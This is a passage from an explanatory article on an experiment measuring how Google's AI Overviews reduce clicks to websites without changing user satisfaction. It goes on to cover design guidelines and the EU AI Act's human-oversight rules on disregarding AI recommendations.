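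The researchers randomly divided them into three groups:

- 396 people saw Google's results as usual.
- 374 people saw the same results without AI Overviews, which the extension removed. The other results moved up to fill the gap.
- 295 people got Google's AI Mode, a chatbot that replaces the results page, for every search.

The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an AI Overview to someone in the second group, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search with and without the summary. Google produced one for about four searches in ten.

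The table shows the results for those searches from the paper's June 2026 revision, as reported by the marketing news site PPC Land.

| Searches that triggered an AI Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, not counting adverts | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches without any such click | 73% | 54% |

*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that showing the summaries reduced clicks by 39.8% and increased searches without a click by 34.5%, compared with hiding them. Measured from the usual results page, where the summaries appear, hiding them raised clicks by about 66% and cut searches without a click by about 26%. The April draft gave slightly smaller effects for showing the summaries, with a 38% fall in clicks and a 33% rise in searches without one.

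The effect is convincing because it appeared only on searches that triggered an AI Overview. On other searches, where the extension had nothing to hide, the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66 times per search in the April draft). Both groups also searched about as often. Over the two weeks, people who saw no summaries made about 23.5 clicks from searches that triggered an Overview, compared with 16 for those who saw them.

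### Why people clicked less

The obvious explanation is that people read the summary and felt no need to go further. The June revision supports this, because the effect was clear only when people were looking for information. It was small or uncertain when they were looking for a particular website or something to buy, though there were fewer of those searches.

Some of the effect may come from the layout, because hiding an AI Overview moves the ordinary results up the page. In the April draft, hiding a summary at the very top raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, whereas hiding one lower down made no difference (0.68 and 0.69). Agarwal and Sen point out that Google chooses where to put each summary, so the searches with lower summaries may have been different. To separate the effect of the layout from that of the answer, an experimenter could fill the same space with something that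 didn't answer the question.

Hiding the summaries led people to read more of the sources, and the additional clicks don't seem to have been careless. PPC Land reports that people who couldn't see the summaries were no more likely than those who could to go straight back to the results or leave a page within ten seconds, and they spent about as long on the pages they opened.

Hiding the summaries added about 0.28 clicks per search for people who had said beforehand that they were comfortable with AI tools, compared with 0.15 for the rest. The effect did not differ significantly between people who trusted AI-generated information more and those who trusted it less. This is another sign that trust measured by questionnaire is a poor guide to reliance.

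### Nobody missed the summaries, or noticed they had gone

At the end, people rated their satisfaction with Google Search, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Both groups averaged about 4 out of 5 on all three questions, and the estimates are precise enough that a large difference between the groups is unlikely. Hiding the summaries also had no clear effect on people's trust in AI-generated information.

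The researchers conclude that AI Overviews take visitors away from websites without measurably improving the experience of searching. The survey results fit that conclusion, but the survey could have missed small benefits because people were rating all their searches, most of which never triggered a summary. Saving a few seconds on some searches might be useful without changing anyone's rating of Google. People may also value the summaries more on a phone, where opening several pages is more annoying, and the study covered only desktop computers.

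More than 95% of people in both groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure. Few people can therefore have changed their behaviour to suit the researchers, which makes the comparison more reliable. But because the extension imposed the change without their knowledge, nobody had a sense of control. The study therefore can't show whether people would like a switch, trust Google more for offering one, or use it well.

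A real switch would probably change behaviour less than the experiment did. People comfortable with AI relied most on the summaries and seem the least likely to turn them off. People who dislike AI would be keener to use the switch, but many already scroll past the summary to the links.

The third group's behaviour hints that people who notice AI they don't want will try to avoid it, as people did in the cars when the help got in their way. Many people assigned to AI Mode removed the extension or installed another one to get round it, using the same Web filter that Corbett recommends. Those who stayed rated their satisfaction at 2.9 out of 5, and the true average is probably lower because the unhappiest people had left.

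### Clicks are not correct answers

The experiment also doesn't show whether people ended up believing the right thing, which matters most for appropriate reliance. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), the plan registered before the study, lists clicks, scrolling and time spent as the main outcomes. Agarwal and Sen didn't ask people questions with known answers or check whether the summaries were right.

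The extension records a search without a click in the same way whether the search succeeded or failed. Suppose someone looks up how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. If the summary is right, they get their answer in five seconds and save the time of opening three websites. If it is wrong, they are left with a false belief that one of those websites might have corrected.

The study therefore provides none of the figures needed for the break-even calculation. It does show that hiding a summary makes people look at more evidence, which they must do to catch the summary's mistakes, but the websites they open can also be wrong.

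### What design guidelines and the law ask for

Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) is probably the best-known advice on such controls. It sets out 18 guidelines, which 49 designers and similar practitioners tested against 20 popular products. Three bear directly on optional advice. Designers should make the AI easy to call up when people need it, make it easy to dismiss or ignore when they don't, and provide global controls over what it monitors and how it behaves.

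Firefox does well by this standard. Google Search lets people scroll past a summary but gives them no global control over whether summaries appear. The guidelines don't settle which design is best. A tool could satisfy all three by showing advice on request or by letting people hide it, and the default affects what most people see. The test also measured whether the guidelines were clear and relevant to real products, not whether following them led to better decisions.

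In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess whether people can repay a loan. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to choose not to use it in any particular situation, or to disregard or reverse what it recommends.

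Under the Act, this was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, so companies may not have to comply by the original date.

The Act doesn't cover every tool that might mislead someone. Its high-risk rules may not apply to software that helps a clerk compare a face with an identity card, because the Act exempts software whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

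Article 14 also does not require a hide button. Suppose a bank's screen shows an AI's recommendation beside every loan application, and the loan officer can't hide it but can reject it. This setup would probably meet the requirement, since the officer can disregard the recommendation in any given case. A switch that only the bank's managers could use would not be enough by itself, because the officer has to be able to decide in each case whether to use the recommendation.

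The article calls for those in charge to be able to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Awareness may not help much, since even telling people to ignore the AI's verdicts didn't work in Fysh and Bindemann's face-matching study. A loan officer may therefore have the legal power to set a recommendation aside but find it hard to do so.
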